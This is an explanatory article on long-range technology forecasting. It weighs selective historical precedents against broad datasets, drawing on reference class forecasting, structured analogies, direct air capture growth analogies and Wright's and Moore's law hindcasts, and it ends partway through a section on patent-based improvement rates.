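# Choosing historical precedents or gathering wide data in long-range technology forecasting

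## Two ways of using history to forecast technology

Long-range technology forecasters try to predict, decades ahead, which technologies will arrive, how fast people will adopt them and how they will affect the economy. Nearly all of their evidence comes from history, so they have to decide which parts of history are relevant. In the selective approach, forecasters choose a few historical precedents (past cases that seem to resemble the new one) and explain their choice before forecasting from them. In the broad approach, they gather many cases, or one long record, and use statistical inference to determine what predicts the outcome.

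The choice matters because historical evidence usually supports more than one forecast. Suppose a government wants to know how long a technology invented this year will take to reach a typical country. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, estimated the "adoption lag", the years between an invention and its arrival in a country, for 31 technologies in 139 countries. The oldest is the textile spindle of 1779 and the newest is 4G mobile telephony.

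A forecaster who relies on the whole dataset predicts 41 years, its mean. Another notes that the new technology is digital, looks only at the Internet (6 years) and 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks (8, 7 and 2 years), and predicts well under ten years. A third expects each country to need costly infrastructure first, as with electricity (49 years), the telephone (51) and rail freight (75), and predicts half a century or more.

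All three can defend their cases. The date of invention does not explain the gap, because some newer technologies also spread slowly. The same dataset has solar power at 56 years and electric cars at 37. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) attributes much of the difference to infrastructure. Generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 because the Internet was already there, whereas electric cars needed charging stations to be built. Infrastructure is a sensible reason for preferring some precedents to others, but a forecaster who uses it is adding a judgment about causes to the data.

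*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) found a mean lag of 45 years, close to the newer figure of 41, using only 15 technologies in 166 countries. But the individual lags in the newer data have a standard deviation of 35 years, so the average is a poor guide to any one technology.

### The inside view and the outside view

The vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology, much of it from an embarrassing episode that Kahneman recalls in *Daniel Kahneman: Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s, he assembled a team in Israel to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

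Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He ranked their own team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but no school ever used it.

The team's estimates took the inside view, which starts from the particulars of the case, such as the chapters already written and the plan for the rest. Fox's second answer took the outside view, which starts from the outcomes of other cases. The curriculum teams he remembered were the reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster assigns the new one. The 40% was a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in that class. Fox already knew about these teams when he wrote down his first estimate,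 which was as hopeful as everyone else's.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke that should not count as evidence for the outside view. He defends the outside view more generally, arguing that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies and can reveal that an inside-view forecast is far from it.

With his collaborator Amos Tversky he turned the idea into a procedure. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department that they published in 1979, separated "singular" information, about the case at hand, from "distributional" information, about outcomes in similar cases. They held that people lean far too heavily on the singular kind. Their remedy has five steps, and they work through it with a publisher who must predict the sales of a book:

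1. Choose a reference class, such as books on the same topic.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class. Here the average is 4,000 copies.
3. Ask the expert for an intuitive estimate from the particulars of the book. The publisher says 12,000.
4. Assess how well such experts predict. If the publisher would correctly say which of two manuscripts will sell more in 80% of pairs, a rough index of predictability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.
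5. Pull the intuitive estimate towards the class average by that factor:

forecast = 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies

The formula gives the inside view more weight when outcomes are more predictable. The forecast equals the expert's estimate if predictability is perfect and the class average if there is none. A forecaster needs a class average and some idea of how accurate the experts have been. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that they had no systematic evaluation of the method.

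They also answered an objection that is especially important for technology, which is that a forecast close to the average will almost never predict an outcome more extreme than any yet seen. They agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster who tries to catch the few exceptional cases will wrongly flag many ordinary ones, and that in most situations this does more harm than missing the exceptions. That is less obvious when the exceptional case is a technology that remakes the economy.

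### Where similar cases are plentiful

One of their practical suggestions was to change the units. Two development projects may have very different absolute costs, but a forecaster can still compare the percentage by which each overran its budget. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, built a working method on that comparison, which he calls reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps. The forecaster identifies a class of similar past projects, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg writes that the class must be broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable.

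In 2004 he and the consultancy Cowi did this for the UK Department for Transport. They grouped completed projects into categories with statistically similar risks of overrun and calculated the "uplift", the percentage a planner should add to a budget to limit the risk of exceeding it to a chosen level.

| Type of project | Completed projects in the class | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk of overrun |
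|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

The first recorded use of the method was on the Edinburgh tram. The promoter of Line 2 estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Engineers at Ove Arup, reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, applied the rail uplifts instead. They got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. They did not have to predict which pipes or contractors would cause trouble. The example illustrates the calculation but doesn't test its accuracy, because Flyvbjerg had no final cost to compare with these figures. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects (2017)* later applied the same three steps.

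Transport planning suits the method unusually well because there are dozens of finished projects of each kind, they share a measure of success, and it is clear which class a new project, such as a tramline, belongs to. Even so, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects (2013)*, by Flyvbjerg and co-authors, calls the choice of class "both art and science" and says the hardest part is finding projects with valid data. Projects with good records may also be atypical. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives (2026)*, a study of very large projects, included only those with high-quality written records and warns that the projects left out may have performed worse.

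Flyvbjerg accepted that the reference class becomes harder to choose when the technology is new and unfamiliar. Nuclear fusion is a current example, because no fleet of fusion power plants exists. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) reports that planners for STEP, Britain's fusion power programme, mix several classes: fission plants, big scientific facilities such as CERN, space missions and major transport schemes. Risks may not carry over from one field to another, but the paper still regards the mixture as the only practical source of an empirical correction at this early stage.

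### One case, many classes

The fusion planners have run into what philosophers call the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing about the case determines which class is the right one. As Hájek puts it in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, an event's probability can change with how one classifies the event. He argues that all the main interpretations of probability have versions of this problem, though philosophers usually treat it as a difficulty for those who define probability as frequency.

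The problem of how narrowly to define a class goes back at least to 1876, when the logician John Venn described two opposing principles. A narrower class is closer to the case, but a class that is too narrow contains too few cases for useful statistics. Ryan Beck of the forecasting platform Metaculus quotes Venn in *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* Kahneman and Tversky found the same trade-off in the case of their publisher. Books in general vary too much, while books by the same author may be so few that the new one falls outside the range observed so far.

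Beck gives the example of American inflation early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Prices had risen by more than 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years, a base rate of about 20%, but in none of the most recent 30. Both periods were reasonable choices, but both misled forecasters because few of the years in either included anything like a global pandemic. Beck admits that he relied too heavily on base rates himself.

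In a 2023 interview reproduced on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman advised trying several reference classes and thinking harder if they disagree. This is a sound check, but it gives the forecaster no rule for what to do after thinking harder. Statisticians have proposed such rules, although *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale (2025)* argues that purely statistical tools ease the problem across many predictions at once but cannot solve it for a single one.

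### Why distance makes it worse

A forecast that looks decades ahead is often a single prediction. Kahneman and Tversky gave the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia as examples of problems with little or no relevant distributional information. They added that directly relevant data are always absent in long-term forecasting, since the distribution that matters also lies in the future. They suggested building a substitute. To predict England's share of the market for some new kind of urban transport in 2000, a forecaster would start from its present share across many technologies, adjust for the long-term trend, and then ask how transport is likely to differ. Each step depends on the forecaster's judgment.

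The shortage is worst for questions about the whole world. A road planner has data on 172 roads, but anyone forecasting gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, has only one history to draw on. Dividing that history into centuries gives more data points, but they aren't independent, because each century began with the people, tools and institutions left by the one before.

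Older evidence is thinner. More than half of the observations that Fink and his co-authors collected concern technologies invented before 1900, and they have data on an average of 12 technologies per African country, compared with about 30 per advanced economy. They discarded estimates that were statistically imprecise or placed adoption more than ten years before invention, which left 57%. Some of the remaining estimates still date a country's adoption of the telephone or the car to several years before it was invented.

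Whoever picks precedents for a new technology already knows how the old ones turned out. Adding or dropping one of the 172 roads in the class hardly changes the distribution, but when there are only four or five precedents, each one changes the answer, and the forecaster can see in which direction. This can bias the forecast even if nobody cheats. Kahneman and Tversky warned that experts overrate how predictable past outcomes were once they know them, and that they tend to recall surprises and the memorable cases in which a strong first impression proved right.

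Experience corrects this habit in some trades, but not for someone forecasting the economy of 2075, who will learn the result once, if at all. Weather forecasters, who learn every day whether yesterday's temperature forecast was right, set ranges that contain the true value about as often as they claim. In most other studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it more than 25% of the time.

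### A difference of degree

The broad approach looks like a way out, since it takes the selection of cases out of the forecaster's hands. It takes out only part of it. A wide dataset still needs somebody to choose what to measure, over what period, and what counts as one case, and the adoption lags show how much can hang on this:

- **The variable.** Fink and his co-authors measure solar power by the electricity generated and 4G by the number of people within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Some of the gap between 56 years and 2 may come from that.
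- **The unit.** They count 2G, 3G and 4G as separate inventions, with lags of 8, 7 and 2 years, beside an entry for the cellphone, invented in 1973, with a lag of 14. Treat mobile telephony as one technology and three of the fastest cases in the dataset disappear.
- **The starting date.** They date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973. Battery-powered cars were on the roads in the 1890s, and counting from then would add roughly eighty years to the lag.
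- **The period.** Across all the technologies, the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each later year of invention. Extend that line to an invention of 2025 and it gives a lag of about eight years, far below the plain average of 41. Fit the line only to inventions after 1990, which here means three generations of mobile network, and it gives little more than one year.

The selective and broad approaches differ in degree. A forecaster using the broad approach makes fewer choices about individual cases and more about the dataset, and can at least vary those choices and check whether the result holds. A forecaster using the selective approach states explicitly how the cases are alike, so critics can challenge the comparison.

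The selective and broad approaches have two rivals, and the four would handle a newly invented technology differently. A forecaster taking the selective approach argues in advance that the technology is like, say, electricity, and then forecasts from what happened to electricity. One taking the broad approach includes every technology with usable records and fits a model to find out whether date, type or country predicts the lag. A third approach starts from causes. The forecaster asks what has to happen before people can use the technology, including what must be built and who must pay, and treats past cases mainly as evidence about those mechanisms. Eliezer Yudkowsky took roughly this approach to advanced AI in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The fourth approach keeps the whole dataset but weights each past technology by its similarity to the new one, so electricity might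 count for a lot, the Internet for somewhat less and the spindle for almost nothing.

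## The case for choosing precedents first

Adding cases to an average reduces its random error, but it can also bias the average if the extra cases come from a different process. Suppose a new technology belongs with a group that took 30 years to spread on average, with a standard deviation of 10 years. The mean of four such cases will typically be off by 10/√4 = 5 years. A forecaster then adds 36 technologies that spread for other reasons and took 50 years on average, with the same standard deviation. The random error falls to 10/√40, or about 1.6 years. But 90% of the cases now come from the wrong group, so the mean is about 0.9 × 20 = 18 years too high. With these sample sizes and standard deviations, the larger set gives a better forecast only if the two groups' averages differ by less than about five years.

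This assumes that the forecaster can tell which four cases belong together. A forecaster who picks the wrong four gets both the bias and a large random error. Detailed knowledge of the cases is the most likely basis for a good choice, and much of that knowledge never gets into a dataset. For example, a table of annual output shows how fast the synthetic ammonia industry grew in the twentieth century, but not that governments wanted ammonia for food production and national security. A forecaster needs to know that before expecting another chemical industry to grow as fast.

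For rare events, a large dataset may not exist. Robin Hanson bases his forecasts on only a handful of transitions between past eras of economic growth. Flyvbjerg collected 172 cases for roads, but no one could find that many cases of a country threatening to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam. Two forecasting researchers used that dispute and seven others to test whether a few well-chosen cases help.

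### Structured analogies

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), Green and Armstrong suspected that people who forecast by analogy look for a case that supports the answer they already favour and then stop. Their example is an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, which the US Environmental Protection Agency approved after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Wales, the port officials considered most similar. Two risk analysts pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

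Psychologists divide reasoning by analogy into retrieval, when possible analogies come to mind, and mapping, when a person compares them with the problem. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) explains how both can fail. A person may recall a case because it superficially resembles the problem and miss a better one that shares the problem's underlying structure. People who settle for the first satisfactory case never compare it with the alternatives.

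Green and Armstrong's method tries to prevent this by separating the search for cases from the forecast. It has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short description of the situation and, if possible, lists the outcomes that could follow.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, ideally at least five of them.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
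4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the outcomes on the list.
5. The administrator turns the answers into a forecast with a fixed rule. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the case that the expert had rated most similar.

One of their experts, for instance, considered a hostile bid for a telecommunications company and listed three precedents: a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3). The bank takeover matched the option in which the bid succeeded at about the original price of $43 a share, so that option became the forecast. The administrator doesn't need the expert's own opinion about the bid.

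### The test on eight conflicts

The conflicts were real, and the researchers disguised those that had already happened. They also asked the experts whether they recognised any, and discarded the answers in the eight cases where someone had. Each conflict came with three to six possible outcomes, so guessing would have been right 28% of the time on average. Some experts used the method and others predicted without it.

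| Conflict | Chance | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists' sit-in at a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Sports players' pay demand | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Employee's personal grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Investment in a new technology | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| New retail arrangement | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Dispute over a dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
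| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| **Average** | **28%** | **32%** | **46%** |

The method did better in seven of the eight conflicts. If it made no difference, an advantage this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The journal version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), gives the same averages.

Some detailed results support the argument that a well-understood case is especially informative. When the closest analogy came from an expert's own experience, or that of someone close to them, 49% of forecasts were right, compared with 37% when it came from other people's accounts. Experts who had worked longer as conflict specialists did slightly worse. Experts who could name at least two analogies were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those with only one. Accuracy was highest, at 60%, when an expert had both several analogies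 and direct experience of the closest one, but that figure is based on 23 forecasts.

The fixed rule mattered too. After filling in the form, the experts also gave their own predictions, and 42% of these were right. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted the outcomes of their own analogies, the prediction was right 25% of the time, while the rule, applied to those experts' analogies, was right 45% of the time.

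Green and Armstrong then tried four other rules that drew on all 210 analogies, such as choosing the outcome supported by the most analogies. These scored 39% or 40%, compared with 46% from using only the closest case. This result most favours the selective approach, because a single close case beat a pool of cases that experts already considered relevant, but a gap of six or seven points on eight conflicts is weak evidence.

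The experiment can't show that a few cases are better than a wide dataset, because it compared analogies with unaided judgment, not with a statistical model fitted to many conflicts. The researchers also did not assign experts to the methods at random, and they counted the 44 forecasts from people who could think of no analogies as unaided judgment. Counting them this way probably didn't create the advantage for analogies by itself, since those people were right 34% of the time, slightly more often than the other unaided experts. But people who can recall several similar cases may be better forecasters anyway.

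Earlier evidence was mixed. Green and Armstrong found one test of a related method, which predicted sales during promotions no better than an expert buyer did. In another study, 123 people estimated when they would finish a computer assignment, and those who first recalled similar tasks were less overoptimistic.

The method has also changed since then. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, says administrators usually average the recalled cases, weighting them by similarity, although rules that weighted cases this way were among those that did worse in the original test. The review also cites later advice from the same two researchers to encourage experts to interact. In their experiment, experts who collaborated were right 42% of the time, compared with 44% for those who worked alone, and collaborating took longer.

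### Ammonia as a precedent for carbon removal

With structured analogies, each expert decides what counts as similar. In Systematic Historical Analogue Research for Decision-making, a method published in 2022, researchers first set out what a useful precedent must have in common with the new case, then screen candidates against those criteria. *Can we learn from the past?* (2022), which discusses analogies between past and present societies, similarly recommends that researchers explain why they are using an analogy and compare fewer variables.

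Roberts and Nemet, who developed the 2022 method, have looked for precedents for direct air capture, which uses machines to extract carbon dioxide from ordinary air. The world's plants captured only about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, so their record is a poor guide to how large the industry could become. Roberts and Nemet (2023) chose ammonia synthesis, which began commercially at Oppau in Germany in 1913. Like direct air capture, it extracts a substance from the atmosphere and needs a great deal of energy. They started from the first commercial-scale capture plant, a facility in Louisiana designed for a million tonnes a year. If the industry grew from there as ammonia did, it would capture about a billion tonnes a year by the middle of the century.

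They then argued that this was probably too high, because ammonia had strong political and economic backing that direct air capture lacks, and direct air capture has already developed more slowly. A growth curve fitted to ammonia production would not have revealed the difference in backing. But the history suggests only that the forecast should be lower, and the forecaster still has to guess by how much.

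Even forecasters who agree on the precedent can get very different numbers from it. In 2026, Zurbriggen, Brazzola and colleagues, in *Short-term action is key for gigaton-scale Direct Air Capture by 2050*, also used ammonia, and their median forecast was about 70 million tonnes a year by 2050. They started from an expected 8.8 million tonnes of capacity in 2030 and took ammonia's growth rate to be about 11% a year. Simple compounding gives almost the same answer:

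8.8 × 1.11²⁰ ≈ 71 million tonnes

Growing from one million tonnes to a billion in about 25 years would require an increase of roughly 32% a year. Roberts and Nemet matched the two industries' timelines at their first commercial plants, so their comparison includes ammonia's early years, when it was growing from almost nothing. Zurbriggen and colleagues estimated one rate for ammonia's main growth phase and applied it from 2030. Both approaches are defensible, and the choice between them changes the forecast by a factor of about 14.

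Changing the precedent matters even more. Zurbriggen and colleagues also ran their model with liquefied natural gas, which grew at about 4% a year, and wind power, which grew at about 20%. In *Modeling direct air carbon capture and storage in a 1.5°C climate future*, Edwards, Thomas and colleagues used a different model and different precedents.

| Forecast | Precedent | Carbon dioxide captured per year around 2050 |
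|---|---|---|
| Roberts and Nemet | Ammonia synthesis | About 1,000 million tonnes |
| Zurbriggen and colleagues | Liquefied natural gas | About 20 million tonnes |
| Zurbriggen and colleagues | Ammonia synthesis | About 70 million tonnes |
| Zurbriggen and colleagues | Wind power | About 250 million tonnes |
| Edwards and colleagues | Natural gas pipelines | As little as 200 million tonnes |
| Edwards and colleagues | Solar panels | Up to 4,900 million tonnes |

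A forecaster who knows the engineering can rule out some precedents. Direct air capture designs that use liquid solvents at high temperatures resemble ammonia plants, but Zurbriggen and colleagues consider ammonia an unjustified comparison for designs that use solid filters. They think wind turbines are closer, because manufacturers could mass-produce the filter units. Ruling out comparisons this way does not settle which design will win.

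The criteria also depend on what the forecaster wants to predict. Carbon Brief's *Learning from the contentious history of ‘carbon removal’* draws mainly on forestry projects, which have a long history of political disputes over removing carbon from the air. Such projects are a poor guide to how quickly factories can be built, but they may be more useful than ammonia for predicting whether governments and the public will support those factories.

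### Past energy transitions as a test of climate scenarios

Researchers also use precedents to check other people's forecasts. Climate scenarios often come from models that calculate the cheapest way to meet a temperature target, and those models can produce construction rates that no country could achieve. *Exploring the Feasibility of Low-Carbon Scenarios Using Historical Energy Transitions Analysis* derives tests from past energy transitions and applies them to a scenario that limits warming to 2°C. One test is whether the scenario requires building low-carbon technologies faster than anyone has before.

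It cites scenarios in which the low-carbon share of the world's energy could quadruple between 2030 and 2050. Those scenarios would need between 29 and 107 new nuclear plants a year. The lower figure is close to the fastest construction rate of the 1980s, but the upper one, which applies if power stations cannot capture their carbon emissions, has no precedent.

A reactor construction record from the 1980s might have been limited by demand for electricity or by the supply of engineers. These explanations have opposite implications for a scenario that exceeds the record. In *The feasibility of climate action*, Jewell and Cherp (2023) therefore argue that a feasibility assessment needs causal reasoning as well as past cases. They recommend a "feasibility space", in which researchers collect comparable cases, record their outcomes and relevant characteristics, and map the proposed policy alongside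 them. For example, a planner might plot the speed of past nuclear programmes against the size of each country's electricity system and see whether the new proposal falls among them or far outside.

Precedents can also make an ambitious plan look more achievable. IEAGHG's *CCS Industry Build-Out Rates* (2017) compared plans for carbon capture and storage with the growth of similar industries. It found that other industries had expanded at comparable rates when incentives, regulation and demand were strong enough. One success is enough to show that such growth is possible, but to estimate how likely it is, a forecaster must also look at industries that grew slowly despite having the same advantages.

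### When everyone knows how the precedents ended

The most serious objection to choosing precedents is that forecasters can, even unintentionally, pick the ones whose outcomes they like. Someone who wants direct air capture to look promising can compare it with solar panels, while a sceptic can compare it with gas pipelines.

Structured analogies only partly prevent this. Green and Armstrong disguised the conflicts that the experts had to predict, but the experts knew how their own analogies had ended. They rated each case and recorded its outcome in adjoining columns of the same form. An expert who favoured one answer could rate an analogy that supported it 8 instead of 6, and the fixed rule would turn that preference into the forecast.

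A stronger safeguard is to write down the criteria before examining any candidates. Zielonka, Greene and colleagues did this in *Growth projections of hydrogen electrolysis worldwide with evidence from historical analogs*, which forecasts the use of electrolysis, the process of splitting water with electricity to make hydrogen. They started from HATCH, a dataset that covered 148 technologies when Nemet's team introduced it in 2023, according to the La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Nemet's work informs discussions on scaling of carbon removal technologies*. They kept long-lived technologies with records in at least 50 countries and sorted them into three groups: those with the same type of buyer as electrolysis, those about as complex, and those that use a similar amount of material per dollar.

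Because the rules are explicit, a critic can see how much each one matters. For material use, the boundary between "medium" and "high" is 1 kilogram per dollar, and the researchers calculated 1.047 for electrolysis. If they had assumed a price about 5% higher, electrolysis would have fallen into the medium category, along with solar panels and onshore wind, and they would have used a different set of precedents for that group.

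The requirement for records in 50 countries gives the researchers enough data, but it also removes technologies that failed before reaching many countries. A forecaster could write this rule without knowing any candidate's growth rate and still end up with a list of successes. Criteria can favour a theory in the same way. The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) reviewed research on past changes in how countries heat their buildings. It cut 126 publications to 49, partly by keeping only those that used the main theoretical frameworks of one research field.

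Writing the criteria down first is most useful when the forecaster doesn't know how the candidates turned out. It helps less with famous technologies, because their outcomes have already shaped people's ideas about which characteristics matter. Energy researchers consider modularity important partly because solar panels are modular and spread quickly. Someone who makes modularity a criterion for direct air capture can predict, before any screening, that the list will include technologies that spread quickly. The same problem arises when electricity and computing are candidate precedents for AI, since every forecaster knows how they turned out.

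Zielonka and colleagues guard against part of this by testing their method on solar and wind power, whose growth they could compare with the forecasts. They removed each technology from its own list of precedents so that its history could not leak into its forecast. But they already knew that solar had boomed when they wrote the rules, which could have influenced them. A cleaner test would use technologies whose growth nobody involved had looked up, or compare the forecasts for electrolysis with its actual growth once that is known.

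A forecaster can publish the result for every precedent that meets a reasonable set of criteria. Zurbriggen and colleagues did something close to this. They say they chose their three precedents partly to cover a wide range of known growth rates, which is partly why their forecast is so wide, from 20 to 250 million tonnes. A government deciding how far to rely on direct air capture can use this range, but can't infer from it how likely each outcome is.

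## The case for gathering wide data first

To judge how likely each outcome in a range is, a forecaster needs to know how often similar forecasts have missed, and by how much. A forecaster can learn this from dozens of technologies with long records, but not from the three precedents that Zurbriggen and colleagues used.

A larger sample also reduces the error from relying on cases that are only superficially similar. A forecaster who starts by collecting data on every technology with usable records will include unremarkable ones that would otherwise be overlooked, and can see how much outcomes normally vary.

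The strongest reason to gather data widely is to test forecasting methods properly. In a hindcast, researchers pick a past year, forecast from the data available then, and score the result against later data. This guards against overfitting, where a model fits the accidents of past data and so describes the past well but predicts badly. Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight conflicts, whereas researchers who study technology costs have scored thousands of forecasts.

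### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, it holds that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made.

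Moore's law: cost = a × e^(−rt)

Wright's law: cost = b × x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is cumulative production, a and b are constants, and r and w measure how quickly cost falls.

The difference matters for policy because a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it under Wright's law, but not under Moore's law, where progress depends only on time. But the two laws give the same forecast whenever production grows exponentially. Suppose solar panels get 10% cheaper each year while cumulative production doubles every three years, which is roughly what happened for several decades. Each doubling then coincides with a price drop of about 27% (1 − 0.9³), and both laws fit equally well.

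Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these laws and four others on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They included every technology they could find with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production data in a consistent unit. The longest record covered 39 years. For each possible starting year, they fitted each law to all the earlier data and forecast the cost in every later year.

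| Formula | What predicts cost | Performance in the hindcast |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production a year earlier | Similar to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse than Wright at long range |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worse at long range |
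| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on later data |

The Nordhaus formula shows why the test was necessary. A researcher who judged the formulas by how well they described the past would have rated it highly. Nagy and colleagues attribute its failure to overfitting, and they suspect that the extra variable also hurt the Sinclair formula.

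Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. A later hindcast, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also gave Wright's law only a slight advantage. When one law was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Moore's law and Wright's law will give different forecasts if production stops growing exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would provide all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Under Moore's law, solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while under Wright's law, with plausible scenarios for slower growth, it would cost $12 to $15. Baumgärtner and Farmer consider the choice between the laws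 an open question. Military production in the Second World War offers some evidence, because governments suddenly ordered far more of certain products. According to a 2020 study, accumulated experience and a general trend over time contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

### How large the errors should be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a forecast from Moore's law is likely to miss. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, so each year it changes by the technology's average rate plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The forecast extends the latest cost at the average rate of the past m years.

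Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and τ the number of years ahead. The error has two sources:

1. New shocks arrive every year. If they are independent, their variances add up to τK² after τ years.
2. The forecaster has estimated the average rate from only m yearly changes, so that estimate has a variance of K²/m. Extending it for τ years multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ², giving τ²K²/m.

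Adding the two gives:

variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast 20 years ahead, the formula gives these results. The last column uses K = 0.15, the value for solar panels, and converts the error from logarithms into a multiple of the cost.

| Years of data | Variance | Typical error | Solar panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | K²(20 + 80) = 100K² | 10K | Wrong by a factor of 4.5 |
| 20 | K²(20 + 20) = 40K² | 6.3K | Wrong by a factor of 2.6 |
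| Unlimited | 20K² | 4.5K | Wrong by a factor of 2 |

With five years of data, most of the error comes from not knowing the trend. More data would help a great deal, but even a forecaster who knew the trend exactly would typically be off by a factor of two.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They based each forecast on only six years of prices (five yearly changes) and looked up to 20 years ahead. The short window allowed them to make 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's own estimated K, which made errors for a volatile technology such as DNA sequencing comparable with those for a steady one such as milk. They could then pool the errors, treating all the technologies as following the same random process and differing only in rate and volatility.

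The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicted, but their average square was about twice the predicted value, probably because the shocks aren't independent. A year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond added a correlation between successive years to the formula. With the value they chose, the typical error 20 years ahead rises from 10K to about 13K with five years of data, and from 6.3K to about 8.6K with 20 years of data.

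They chose a correlation of 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones. Estimating the correlation separately for each technology gave an average of only about 0.27. This weakens the test somewhat, although adjusting a single number can't do much to make thousands of forecasts at 20 different distances fit.

Other checks support the result. Longer windows, up to 16 years, reduced the errors roughly as predicted, so the older data were still useful. When the researchers randomly discarded about half the technologies, the pattern of errors barely changed.

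They then applied the method to solar panels, using 33 years of price changes up to 2013. If the decline continued, the logarithm of the price would fall by about 1.7 by 2030, and the corrected formula gives a typical error of about 1.0. The price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013 only if the forecast were too low by more than about 1.65 typical errors, which has a roughly 5% chance of happening. Their trend implies a price of about $0.30 per watt in 2023, down from $0.82 in 2013. The actual price was about $0.26, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer's figures, and the gap is slightly larger after adjusting for inflation.

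The central forecast for solar panels came entirely from solar's own history. The other 52 technologies showed only how much confidence to place in it. That is a narrower benefit than the broad approach seems to offer, but Zurbriggen and colleagues' range for direct air capture lacked it.

Experts have often done badly on the same questions. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer point out that models of climate and the economy used to substantially overestimate the future cost of renewable energy, while extrapolated trends did quite well. But trends have their own biases. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a 2024 review, describes a 2021 comparison of experts with both cost laws on six energy technologies, in which every method tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.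 In Farmer and Lafond's wider sample, the longest-range forecasts predicted slightly faster cost reductions than occurred, so a correction based on energy technologies would have made them worse.

### Technologies with no cost record

Both laws need a history of costs, and most technologies don't have one. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried using patents instead. They sorted 97% of about five million US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 groups, each with a shared function and body of knowledge, such as optical data storage or candles. They formed each group from patents that two official classification systems had placed in the same pair of categories.

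They then measured how central each patent is in the network of citations, which depends on how often it lies on a path connecting other patents. Earlier work on 30 technologies with measured improvement rates had found that those with more central patents improved faster. Singh and colleagues fitted a formula to the same 30 technologies and applied it to all 1,757 groups:

yearly improvement ≈ e^(6.22X − 4.97)

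X is the average centrality of the group's patents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before a statistical correction, the estimated improvement rate is about 15% a year at a centrality of 0.5 and about 29% at 0.6.

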